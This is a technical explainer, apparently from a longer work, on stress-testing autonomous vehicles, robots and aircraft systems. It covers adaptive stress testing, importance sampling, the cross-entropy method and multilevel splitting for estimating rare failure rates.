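Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use reinforcement learning to find the most likely failure. An algorithm called the adversary chooses a disturbance xₜ at each time step, when the simulation is in state sₜ, and receives a reward:

- log p(xₜ | sₜ) at each step before the end, where p(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability of that disturbance in that state
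- R_E, a constant of zero or more, if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without a failure, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how far the run was from failing

The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the one with the highest total is the most likely. The penalty for ending without a failure has to be large, or the adversary could score best by choosing only ordinary disturbances and never causing a failure.

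*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. At each step, the adversary sets six numbers: the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity, each in two directions. The simulator moves the pedestrian and passes the distorted measurements to the car. A filter smooths them, and the driving model determines whether the car brakes. The simulator then returns whether a collision has occurred and how unusual the disturbance was. This continues until there is a collision or time runs out.

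The reward in this experiment is −log(1 + M) for each ordinary step. M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the six numbers are from their expected values relative to their normal variation. The expected values describe a pedestrian who holds a steady course and a sensor that makes no errors, so an undisturbed step has a reward of zero. A run without a collision ends with a penalty of 10,000 plus 1,000 times the final distance between car and pedestrian. The table applies this formula to four invented runs.

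| Run | Cost of disturbances | Final penalty | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian ends 2 metres away, five steps with M = 3 | 6.9 | 12,000 | −12,006.9 |
| Pedestrian ends 1 metre away, five steps with M = 3 | 6.9 | 11,000 | −11,006.9 |
| Collision, thirty steps with M = 50 | 118 | 0 | −118 |
| Collision, five steps with M = 3 | 6.9 | 0 | −6.9 |

Early in training, the adversary learns from the distance penalty to bring the pedestrian closer. Once it can cause collisions, it can improve only by reducing the penalty for its disturbances.

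In one scenario from *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020), a car starts 35 metres from a crossing at 11.2 metres per second, and a pedestrian starts four metres from the middle of the near lane and walks at 1.4 metres per second. The adversary found a collision with a total reward of −1.7, which means it hardly had to intervene. This is because, at these speeds, the pedestrian reaches the middle of the lane after 2.9 seconds and the car reaches the crossing after 3.1. The driving model ignored anyone who had not yet stepped onto the road, so it reacted too late. Koren and colleagues suggest making the model also respond to pedestrians beyond the kerb.

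The other two scenarios were less useful because the adversary made a pedestrian walk into the car, and developers could learn nothing from these collisions about how to improve the car. Testers can avoid this problem by counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, but they then need a formal definition of blame.

The reward also measures likelihood only roughly. If disturbances follow a bell curve, as in the pedestrian model, each step lowers the log-probability by M²/2. One step with M = 10 then lowers it by 50, while ten steps with M = 1 lower it by 5 in total. But the reward's penalty for each step is log(1 + M), which gives 2.4 for the single violent step and 6.9 for the ten mild ones, so the search favors the far less likely sequence. The reward recommended in the 2020 formulation is proportional to the log-probability, which avoids this reversal.

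Even a good search may need many runs. A neural network trained as the adversary needed about 800,000 simulator steps in each scenario with one pedestrian, which is 8,000 runs of 100 steps. World Engine's eight GPUs would need roughly six hours to simulate that many of its four-second scenes. Koren and colleagues report that Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the disturbances tried so far, needed up to 1.6 billion steps, but they multiplied the average number of steps in a single tree search by 100 to represent confidence in the result. In the four-metre scenario, one tree search found its first collision after about 18,500 steps, although that collision was less likely than the one the network found.

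Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, before it became an international standard. Their adversary influenced how the pilots flew when the system was not giving them instructions. The adversary found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. Plain random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters in the same computing time. In some of the three-aircraft cases, pairs of aircraft exchanged conflicting messages, and the system instructed all three to follow the same vertical rate. The developers already knew of this rare fault and were working on it.

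The search found no near-collisions in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters. Either none were possible or the adversary missed them. The rule of three cannot show which, because the adversary did not draw its runs at random from the operating distribution.

A variant of the method runs two versions of a system side by side and rewards the adversary when one fails and the other does not. From 2,700 starting encounters in each direction, it found 28 near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with its predecessor. The robot's developers could use such a search to look for failures that a software update introduced.

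### Learning from the failures of earlier versions

Sometimes there is no useful margin. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) studied this problem with two simulated agents. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall, and the other controlled a humanoid body and failed if the body fell over. The tester could choose the track or the starting posture, but learned only whether the run had failed.

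A typical fully trained humanoid fell once in 110,000 runs, so its own failures were too rare to train a predictor. Earlier versions had fallen much more often, so the researchers used records from training to fit a neural network that predicts the chance of failure from the starting state and the version of the agent. To choose each test, they drew a batch of starting states at random and ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. They repeated this until the agent failed.

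The table shows the median number of runs needed to find one failure across five agents in each domain.

| Agent | Random testing | With the predictor | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

The saving in time was smaller. For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours on average to find a failure, against 6 minutes with the predictor. Training the predictor took another 70 minutes, which reduced the gain to 61-fold. A simpler method was to retest every starting state that had caused a failure during the agent's training. This method needed a median of about 10,000 runs to find a failure for the humanoid. It found none for one agent, because that agent had learned to handle those states while still failing in others.

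The predictor only has to rank starting states by how likely the final agent is to fail from them. If the chance of failure is g(x) × h(θ), where g(x) is the difficulty of starting state x and h(θ) is the weakness of version θ, then an error in h changes every score by the same factor and doesn't affect the ranking. An early version that fails 100 times as often as the final one also provides 100 times as many failures from which to learn g in the same number of runs.

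This reasoning does not hold if the final agent fails in different states from earlier versions. Suppose early versions of the robot slipped on wet leaves, and an update fixed this but made the robot misread a new type of kerb. The predictor would still choose wet leaves for most tests. With ten candidates per batch, it chooses a state from the lower half of its ranking only if all ten candidates come from that half, which happens once in 1,024 batches. Random testing would pick such a state half the time. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient when old and new failures have nothing in common. Using part of the budget for random tests makes testers less likely to miss the new failures.

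### Comparisons at equal budgets

Claims that one search is faster than another mean little unless both had the same budget. The falsification category of ARCH-COMP, a verification competition, gives every tool ten attempts per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations in each, according to *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports that the tools in the 2024 competition succeeded at nearly the same rate but differed considerably in how many simulations they needed. A tool called FREAK needed very few, but failed on two problems that the paper's own tool solved.

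*Where World Models Break* (2026) compares three searches for inputs on which a world model performs badly. Each search could test 64 of 12,016 candidates. Random search reached the chosen failure threshold in 10.9% of attempts. GP-UCB, which fits a surrogate model to the results so far and favours candidates whose predicted performance is poor or uncertain, reached it in 40.6%. The paper's own method, BasinLens, reached it in 54.7%. Both methods clearly beat random search, but the gap between them could be due to chance (p = 0.061). BasinLens did significantly better than GP-UCB on the average of the worst scores found.

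For driving, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, gave four methods the same computing time in three scenarios: 3 hours for a pedestrian crossing the road, 2.5 for a car cutting in and 6 for a highway lane change. They ran each method six times per scenario. All four used the same evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most dangerous cases found so far. They differed in how they evaluated each new case:

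- in a simple, fast simulator
- in a detailed, slow simulator
- with a surrogate model, falling back on the detailed simulator when the prediction was uncertain
- in whichever simulator a classifier selected, using the simple one only if it expected both to give the same verdict

The table gives the average number of failures per search that were confirmed in the detailed simulator. The percentage in brackets is the share of all failure clusters (groups of similar failures) that the method reached.

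| Evaluation | Pedestrian | Cutting in | Lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 17 (23%) | 0 (0%) | 6 (22%) |
| Detailed simulator | 76 (60%) | 129 (83%) | 16 (77%) |
| Surrogate model | 164 (11%) | 88 (17%) | 37 (55%) |
| Classifier's choice | 247 (94%) | 177 (100%) | 44 (88%) |

The classifier did best throughout, but the budget did not include its training. For the pedestrian scenario, collecting the training data took 7.4 hours. Sorokin and colleagues spread this time over six searches and report 62 seconds per failure. A single search would take 10.4 hours including data collection, or about 152 seconds per failure, compared with 142 for the detailed simulator alone. The classifier would save time overall from the second search onward. It also missed some failures. Among sampled pedestrian cases that had passed in the simple simulator and had not been rerun, 20% failed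 when later run in the detailed one.

### Frequency and repeated failures

The main objection to all these searches is that finding a failure does not show how often it occurs. Lee and colleagues found a near-collision in 18% of encounters, but this is not a failure rate. They also cite almost six million simulated encounters in which a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision rate of 0.017%, about a thousand times lower.

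Searches also tend to return the same failure many times. The 28 near-collisions specific to ACAS X came from ten starting encounters. In the pedestrian scenario above, the surrogate model helped find twice as many failures as the detailed simulator alone but reached 11% of the clusters instead of 60%. A developer who wants to know how many different things could go wrong would therefore do better without the surrogate model.

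Testers can include likelihood in the search, as adaptive stress testing does, which helps developers prioritize plausible failures over absurd ones. The search also gives an upper limit on the probability of any single failing sequence, but not on the total probability of all failing sequences. Suppose a sensor fault causes one failing run with a probability of one in a million, while 10,000 slightly different floods each cause a failing run with a probability of one in ten million. The search should return the sensor fault, although the floods together cause a thousand times as many failures.

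Likelihood terms can even make failures harder to find. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that without a distance term, an adversary may learn to take only likely actions and never reach a failure. They used Go-Explore, an algorithm that stores promising states and returns to them to explore further. Without a distance term, it found collisions at a pedestrian crossing in scenarios where other reinforcement learning methods had failed.

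Diversity terms address the repeated failures. If c(x) is the safety margin that the search tries to reduce, a tester can add a penalty:

c′(x) = c(x) + λ × (similarity of x to the nearest failure already found)

A larger λ pushes the search further from known failures. The tester has to define similarity between failures, and the definition can mislead. For example, it may treat collisions with cyclists arriving from the left and from the right as different, although the same software fault may cause both.

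A tester needs a separate stage to estimate how often failures occur. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, argue that a search may keep finding one type of failure, such as the most likely or the first it found. They instead train several adversaries to cover different types and reweight the results to estimate the overall rate. This stage can take many more runs than the search. With their predictor, Uesato and colleagues needed a median of 33 runs to find a case where a humanoid fell, but 15,000 to estimate its failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

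## How can tests biased toward rare states still give the true failure rate?

A tester who simulates only floods will see the delivery robot fail in about 5% of runs, although it fails on only 6.1 of every 100,000 trips in real use. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each run by how common its conditions are in real use relative to the test. If floods are 300 times as common in the test as in real use, each failure in a flood should count as 1/300 of a failure.

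### Weighting each run

Let p(x) be the probability of run x under the operating distribution, and let f(x) be 1 if the system fails in that run and 0 otherwise. The overall failure rate, still written as p alone, is the average of f(x) over real use:

p = Σ p(x) f(x)

Now take a proposal distribution q(x), and multiply and divide every term by it:

p = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x)

The total is the same, but the sum is now an average over runs drawn from q. The tester can therefore draw n runs from q, give each one the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and calculate

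estimate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)

This estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is exactly p. The derivation requires q(x) to be above zero for every run that can both occur and fail, a requirement called the support condition. If the company leaves floods out of the test, the estimate settles at 1.1 failures per 100,000 trips instead of 6.1, and adding runs makes it look more certain without correcting it.

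Being unbiased doesn't make an estimate precise. The variance of a single weighted result is

Σ p(x)² f(x) / q(x) − p²

Because q(x) is in the denominator, a failure that the proposal makes very unlikely can dominate the variance.

### A thousand robot trips

Suppose the company simulates 1,000 trips, choosing each from one of three strata: ordinary conditions with probability 40%, heavy rain with 30% and a flooded crossing with 30%. Within each stratum, it draws trips at the relative frequencies they have in real driving, so each trip's weight is its stratum's share of real trips divided by that stratum's share of the test.

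| Stratum | Share of real trips | Share of test | Weight | Expected failures in 1,000 runs | Added to the estimate by one failure, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 98.9% | 40% | 2.47 | 0.0004 | 247 |
| Heavy rain | 1% | 30% | 1/30 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Flooded crossings | 0.1% | 30% | 1/300 | 15 | 0.33 |

A typical test finds about 15 failures in floods and none elsewhere. The estimate is 15 × (1/300) / 1,000, or 5 per 100,000, which is close to the true rate of 6.1. About one test in four also includes a failure in rain, which raises the estimate by 3.3 per 100,000. By comparison, 1,000 random trips give an estimate of zero 94% of the time.

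The variance formula gives 2.9 millionths per run for the biased test and 61 millionths for random trips. The biased test therefore has about 21 times less variance, and its 1,000 runs estimate the failure rate as precisely as about 21,000 random trips. With 1,000 runs, the relative standard error is 89% for the biased test, compared with 405% for random trips.

Ordinary trips cause 83% of the remaining variance. A single failure on an ordinary trip would have a weight of 2.47 and raise the estimate to about forty times the true rate. This happens in only one test in 2,500, and in the others the standard error is about 37% of the true rate. A tester who estimates the standard error from a single test will therefore usually report about 37%, when the correct figure is 89%.

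Although ordinary trips almost never fail, cutting them to 5% of the test would shrink the gain over random trips from 21-fold to threefold. This is because a failure on an ordinary trip would be eight times less likely to appear but would have eight times the weight.

The test also gives the company little evidence about ordinary conditions. By the rule of three, 400 ordinary runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.75%, which would mean about 740 failures per 100,000 trips overall. The estimate of 5 is near the truth because the robot is reliable in ordinary conditions, but the company has to establish that reliability from other evidence or by dividing its budget differently.

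### Learning a proposal

There is a proposal with no variance at all:

q*(x) = p(x) f(x) / p

The ideal sampling distribution, q*, draws only runs that fail, in proportion to how often they occur. For the robot, 82% of these runs would be in floods, 16.4% in rain and 1.6% on ordinary trips. Every run would have the weight p(x)/q*(x) = p, so a single run would give the exact failure rate. But the formula for q* contains p, the failure rate the tester wants to find, and using it requires knowing in advance which runs fail. Collecting such runs by simulating random trips and keeping the failures takes about 16,400 trips per failure.

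The cross-entropy method approaches this ideal in rounds. The tester picks a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, such as bell curves, and looks for the member closest to q* in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure that heavily penalises a distribution for giving little probability to runs that q* makes likely. To reduce this divergence, the tester fits the distribution to the failures seen so far, each counted by its weight. Early rounds contain no failures, so the tester uses the most dangerous runs instead and raises the required level of danger in each round.

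For example, suppose a sensor error follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the robot fails when the error exceeds 4, which has a probability of one in 31,600. In each round, the tester uses the worst tenth of the runs to adjust only the centre of the proposal. With enough runs per round, the method proceeds as follows.

| Round | Centre of the proposal | Threshold for the worst tenth | Weighted average above the threshold |
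|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4 (the true limit) | 4.23 |

Each average becomes the next centre. In the third round, more than a tenth of the runs are real failures, so the method stops raising the threshold. With the final centre of 4.23, 59% of runs fail, and 450 runs are enough for a relative standard error of 10%, compared with about 3.2 million under random sampling.

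Real systems have many more variables. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* applied the method to two kilometres of Interstate 80 in California, with five cars around the one under test. The researchers first trained models to imitate human drivers in recorded traffic. The proposal could adjust about 500 numbers: the starting positions, angles and speeds of the cars, and 404 weights in the neural network that drove the other five. A run counted as dangerous if the time left before a collision fell below a threshold. Under the learned proposal, the other cars boxed in the car under test, and those behind it drove 20% faster.

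Sampling from the learned proposal produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as random sampling, which the paper presents as a speed-up of the same size. That figure leaves out the runs used to learn the proposal. For the first driving model, at the strictest threshold, 100,000 runs from the proposal had a standard error of 8.9 per million, compared with 14.1 for the same number of random runs. But learning the proposal had taken another 500,000 runs, and 600,000 random runs would have had a standard error of about 4.5. The second model drove by camera and was about 15 times slower to simulate, so the researchers used only 20,000 runs for learning. At the strictest threshold for this model, the method had a smaller reported error than random sampling would have had with the same total number of runs.

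### Proposals that react to the situation

The highway proposal sets everything at the start of a run. A cyclist can change course every half second, though, and the most dangerous moment to swerve depends on where the robot is by then. A state-dependent proposal draws each disturbance xₜ according to the current state sₜ, and the weight of the whole run is a product over its time steps:

w = Π p(xₜ | sₜ) / q(xₜ | sₜ)

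The robot's own decisions and the simulator's physics have the same probabilities in both distributions, so they cancel.

Products like this can become unstable. If the proposal shifts a bell-shaped disturbance by half a standard deviation at every step, the average squared weight after T steps is e^(T/4), compared with 1 without a shift. That is about 150 after 20 steps and about 72 billion after 100. Shifting only five of the 100 steps keeps it at 3.5.

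Feng and Liu, who had earlier described the curse of rarity, based their method on such sparse interventions. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023), all the surrounding vehicles drive as people normally do until a critical moment, when a neural network sets the probability that the most dangerous vehicle makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. At all other moments the ratio in the product is 1. In the basic experiment, the researchers also removed 99.8% of time steps from the training data because nothing critical happened in them.

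During training, the network receives a penalty only for crashes, and the penalty grows with the crash's weight. The average penalty equals the first term of the variance formula, so the network learns to produce crashes that are frequent in the test and not too unlikely in traffic. Training a network only to maximise crashes would not favour those that are more likely in traffic.

The basic experiment simulated 400 metres of a two-lane highway. The tested car crashed in 0.32% of the biased runs but in only 0.000016% of random ones, so a crash in the biased test had an average weight of about 1/20,000. Reaching the chosen precision took 91,000 biased runs on average, compared with 190 million random ones. The reduction was also about 2,000-fold for trips of two and four kilometres, and a little under 1,000-fold for 25 kilometres.

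Feng and colleagues compared the weighted crash rate with the rate from 234 million random runs and found that the two agreed. This is unusually good evidence that the weights worked, although the random runs would have contained only about 37 crashes. The rate from those runs therefore has a standard error of about 16%, and the comparison is less precise for each type of crash.

They then put a real car on two test tracks in Michigan and surrounded it with simulated vehicles. Their estimates took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that random testing would need 25 million and 21 million tests to reach the same precision. Those figures must come from the estimated crash rate, because nobody can run that many track tests. If the method missed half of all crashes, the calculated speed-up would double. The test counts also exclude the simulated driving used for training.

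*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) presents SPAIS, a method intended to make the learning more stable. SPAIS keeps a set of simulated runs and proposes a replacement for each one in every round. It always accepts a replacement with a higher weight and sometimes one with a lower weight. Near misses get partial credit, so the method can make progress before it has found a failure. Over time, the set comes to resemble the failures in their true proportions, and a neural network trained on the set learns which disturbances to apply in each state.

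The researchers compared four methods on four simulated systems, with ten trials of 50,000 runs each. PG-AIS, one of the methods that Corso and colleagues proposed in 2022, also reacts to the state. The table shows each method's average error as a percentage of the failure rate, followed by how much the error varied.

| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Random sampling | Cross-entropy | PG-AIS | SPAIS |
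|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 2.0 | −39 ± 99 | −54 ± 5 | −41 ± 28 | −4 ± 6 |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 5.9 | +15 ± 36 | −22 ± 11 | −26 ± 55 | −2 ± 13 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | +30 ± 55 | −18 ± 50 | −91 ± 10 | −5 ± 27 |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 6.6 | +39 ± 88 | +63 ± 175 | −91 ± 45 | +6 ± 10 |

SPAIS was the most accurate on all four. Its average errors may be no larger than the 4% to 7% uncertainty in the reference values, which came from ten million random runs. PG-AIS estimated less than a tenth of the true rate for both aircraft systems, so a proposal that depends on the state can still give poor estimates.

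### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

The cross-entropy estimate for the pendulum is the most worrying result in the table because it was 54% too low yet hardly varied between trials. A pendulum can fall left or right, but the learned proposal pushed it in only one direction. A tester who didn't know the true rate would have taken the agreement between trials as a sign of accuracy.

Suppose the robot in the sensor example also fails when the error is below −4. The true failure rate doubles, but the tester still uses the proposal centred on 4.23. This proposal satisfies the support condition, because a bell curve gives every value some probability, so the estimate remains unbiased. But the chance that a run lands below −4 is only about one in ten thousand trillion, and such runs would have an average weight of about 300 billion. In practice the tester never sees one. The 450 runs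 therefore give about half the true failure rate, with a reported error of 10%.

Arief and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When a bell-curve proposal covers only one of two failure regions, the estimate settles near the probability of that region alone, and the error calculated from the runs can still look acceptable. In their test on a two-dimensional problem with a known answer, the cross-entropy method with a single bell curve gave estimates about 50% too low, with a calculated relative error below 5% in most settings. The method performed well with two bell curves.

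The highway study may contain a milder case. At one of the looser thresholds, the estimated rate was 133 dangerous runs per 100,000 from 1.3 million random runs and 108 from the learned proposal. For the camera-based model, the proposal's estimates were 33% to 56% below the random ones at all four thresholds. The clearest of these gaps is about 2.5 standard errors. The gaps could be due to chance, especially as the four estimates share the same runs, but they could also appear if the proposal missed a dangerous region. Feng and colleagues also saw underestimation when the network collected its training data with the policy it was still learning, and they avoided it by collecting the data with a fixed policy.

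One way to limit the weights is to draw some of the runs from the operating distribution. If these make up a share α of the n runs, no weight can exceed 1/α, and the variance is at worst about the same as for a random test with αn runs. Corso and colleagues call this defensive importance sampling. The 40% of ordinary trips in the robot's test work in a similar way. In the sensor example, drawing 20% of the 450 runs at random would limit the weights to 5, but the chance of finding the missing region would be only 0.3%, so the estimate would still usually be half the true value.

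Another defence is to use several adversaries, as Corso and colleagues do. The tester can then weight each run using the average of all the adversaries' proposal distributions. This works only if a person or an earlier search has already found those failures.

### An upper bound instead of an estimate

Deep-PrAE, Arief and colleagues' method for mapping failures, gives an upper bound on the failure rate. The bound relies on an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity: if a situation causes a failure, any situation that is at least as extreme in every respect causes one too. Under this assumption, if the robot safely crosses 20 centimetres of water at one metre per second, it will also safely cross shallower water at lower speeds.

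Each safe run therefore shows that a rectangle of milder situations is also safe. The method combines these rectangles and treats everything outside them as a possible failure. The resulting region has a jagged edge, so the method trains a neural network to learn a smoother one, then adjusts the network's threshold until it classifies only situations inside the rectangles as safe.

The next stage estimates the probability of landing in that region. An optimiser searches for the region's dominating points, which are the most likely situations in its different parts, and the method centres a bell curve on each. Because the region now has a known shape, the search can continue until every part has a centre. This stage needs no further simulation, since the neural network classifies each sampled situation as inside or outside the region. The same method gives a lower bound when the region is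 instead made up of every situation more extreme than a known failure.

In the two-dimensional problem, the bounds always contained the true value, even though the first stage used runs from the single bell curve that had missed a region. Arief and colleagues also simulated a car following another for 60 seconds while the leading car changed its acceleration at random 15 times. Random sampling found no crash in 10,000 runs. Deep-PrAE needed 42 bell curves, whereas using the jagged region directly required 5,644, which took four times as long to find. They report that 1,000 runs and 400 seconds would be enough to check whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million, compared with 3.7 months for random sampling.

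The reported relative error of about 1% for this check measures how precisely the method calculates the upper bound. The true failure rate may be far lower, and the tester can judge the gap only by also checking the lower bound. The assumption can also be false. If the robot stalls when it enters water too slowly, a safe crossing at one metre per second is no evidence that a crossing at half that speed is safe, and the upper bound could be too low. The car in the experiment followed a simple formula for keeping its distance. There is less reason to expect such regular behaviour from a neural network that drives by camera.

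### Work from 2025 and 2026

Separate failure regions are still a central difficulty. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that cross-entropy estimates become less stable when there are several. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adapts a mixture of proposals and reports accurate results on numerical examples with failure probabilities from one in 100 to one in 100,000. The method's advantage over two existing methods grew as failures became rarer. The delivery robot's failure rate falls within that range, but the crash rate in Feng and colleagues' highway simulation is about 60 times lower than the bottom of it. The problem also affects language models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how the estimate can collapse when a proposal neglects some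 harmful outputs.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with error limits that hold for a finite number of runs. These limits help when a few heavy weights dominate, because the usual standard error can then be badly wrong, but they can also be very wide. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool that the paper discusses, uses only the largest possible weighted result. For the robot's 1,000 biased runs, it guarantees the failure rate only to within about 11 percentage points. That is far too wide for a rate of 0.006%, so a practical guarantee has to use more information about the weights.

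Researchers have also begun to try these samplers on commercial software. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planner of a self-driving truck from Torc Robotics as another vehicle cut in front of the truck. They added errors to the truck's measurements of the other vehicle's position. In 2,000 random runs, there were no collisions. Adaptive stress testing, after 1,000 training runs, caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. A diffusion model trained on the most dangerous errors caused nine collisions in 300 runs, and braking could not have prevented four of them.

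Neither percentage is the truck's failure rate, and the sampler that produced more collisions could be the worse one for estimating that rate. Warner and colleagues found that adaptive stress testing kept producing the same pattern of errors, and that these errors were far less likely to occur than the diffusion model's. After weighting, collisions from such unlikely errors might contribute almost nothing to the overall failure rate.

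The result would also depend on the accuracy of the operating distribution p, because weights correct for the difference between q and p but not for a mistake in p. Warner and colleagues used a bell curve to represent the largest sensor errors that a safety specification would allow, rather than measuring real errors. A correctly weighted rate would therefore apply to a sensor that only just meets the specification.

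## What do states close to a failure add?

Unlike importance sampling, multilevel splitting doesn't require the tester to find a proposal distribution that covers every important kind of failure. It starts with ordinary runs, keeps those that come closest to a failure, and continues many copies of them from that point. Corso and colleagues trace the idea to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris on estimating how many particles get through a material. Splitting helps when a failure is the last of several steps, because each step can be fairly common even if the whole sequence is very rare.

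### Measuring closeness

The distance margin from the cyclist example is one measure of closeness, but it ignores speed. Time to collision takes speed into account:

time to collision = gap / closing speed

If the robot moves at 3 metres per second and is 6 metres behind a van moving at 1 metre per second, its time to collision is 3 seconds. If both move at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite, even when the robot is half a metre behind and would hit the van if the van braked. *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (Zaker, Blom and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of time to collision that other researchers proposed for crossing paths. This version calculates when a vehicle would reach the point where the paths meet.

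A formal safety rule also provides a margin, but splitting needs its value throughout the run, not just at the end. For a rule that must always hold, the margin of an unfinished run is the lowest value so far, so it can never rise. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, update this margin at each time step and store intermediate results to avoid recalculating the margin for every copy.

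The ideal measure would be the probability of failure from the current state, which Bai and colleagues call criticality. A tester who knew that probability would not need splitting, so every practical measure is a proxy for it. For language models there is often no obvious proxy, and *SCARCE* (2026) proposes learning one from data.

### Saving a state and restarting from it

A simulator can save the robot's situation two metres from the cyclist and continue from there a thousand times. The saved state has to include positions, speeds, the robot's estimate of where the cyclist is, its planned path and any running timers. If the tester saves only the positions, each copy restarts without the information the robot had built up over the last few seconds. Each copy also needs new random numbers, or all thousand will do the same thing.

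The method in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) stores such a checkpoint whenever a run reaches a new level of danger. The paper reports that most simulators of communication networks meet the method's requirements. These requirements can be harder to meet with driving software. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) tested OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system whose components exchange messages without a fixed order. They had to force its control components to run in sequence to make the experiments more repeatable.

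Nobody can do this on a real street. A technician can carry the robot back to the kerb, but can't restore the cyclist's balance, the ripples in the water and the exact contents of the robot's memory.

### Splitting step by step

A common version of the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Simulate n ordinary runs and record how close each comes to failure.
2. Set a threshold that a chosen share of them has passed, such as the most dangerous tenth.
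3. Discard the other runs.
4. Copy the survivors, each from the moment it first passed the threshold, until there are n runs again.
5. Continue every copy to the end with fresh randomness.
6. Repeat from step 2 with a stricter threshold, until the threshold is failure itself.

A run can fail only by passing every threshold on the way. If L₁, L₂ and so on stand for passing each threshold, and the last of them, L_K, is the failure, then

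p = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × … × P(L_K | L_(K−1))

The vertical bar means "given that". The tester estimates each factor from the share of runs that pass at that stage, then multiplies the shares. The runs don't need importance-sampling weights, because the copies continue with the same probabilities as in ordinary use.

Norden and colleagues use a version that doesn't restart runs from the middle. When they copy a dangerous case, they change its starting conditions slightly at random and simulate it again. They then accept or reject the change using a rule that keeps the cases in their correct proportions. This avoids saving states, but each change can require a full run.

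### Six stages of one in ten

Suppose the robot hits a cyclist on one trip in a million, and the tester uses six stages with a pass probability of 0.1 each. The product is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 runs per stage, about 100 pass each time, which is enough to estimate each share fairly well. The squared relative error of one stage is (1 − 0.1)/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. For independent stages these squared errors add up:

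relative error ≈ √(6 × 0.009) = √0.054 ≈ 23%

To reach the same error, plain random sampling needs 1/(0.000001 × 0.054), or about 18.5 million runs. Splitting uses about 6,000 runs, most of them partial runs that start close to a failure.

The calculation assumes that the 1,000 runs in each stage are independent draws from all the ways of passing the previous threshold. In practice, the runs are copied from about 100 survivors, and the ten copies of each survivor share the same past. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, call this assumption "a severe limitation", although they expect their broad conclusions to hold without it. The correction used earlier for scenarios from the same clip gives a rough estimate of the effect on the error. If the results of copies from the same survivor have a correlation of 0.1,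 the error rises from 23% to about 31%. With a correlation of 0.5, it rises to about 51%. These estimates still don't account for earlier ancestors that the survivors share.

Bréhier and colleagues also show that, for a given number of stages, equal pass probabilities give the smallest error. Suppose five stages have a pass probability of one in four and the sixth has one in 1,000. The product is again about one in a million, but the relative error with 1,000 runs per stage is now about 100%. There is a 37% chance that no run passes the hard stage, which would make the estimate zero. Splitting saves effort only when the approach to failure is gradual enough to divide into easy stages.

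Using more, smaller steps is better in theory. If the tester discards only the safest run at each step, the formulas of Bréhier and colleagues imply that about 3,800 runs would give the same 23% error. But the computer then has to simulate the replacements one after another, while the six-stage version can simulate a thousand at once.

### Results on simulated vehicles

Norden and colleagues compared splitting with plain sampling on OpenPilot. Each run simulated up to ten seconds of driving on a kilometre of highway, with five other vehicles and varying weather. They measured closeness to failure by the shortest time to collision in a run and counted anything under 0.1 seconds as a failure. Splitting began with 450 cases, and both methods used the same total number of simulations. Plain sampling was more precise for events with a probability above one in 1,000. For failures, which occurred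 in about one run in 10,000, splitting reduced the variance by a factor of up to ten. Four ideal stages, each with a conditional probability of 0.1, would have reduced it by a factor of about 70, so related cases and repeated simulations probably reduced the gain considerably.

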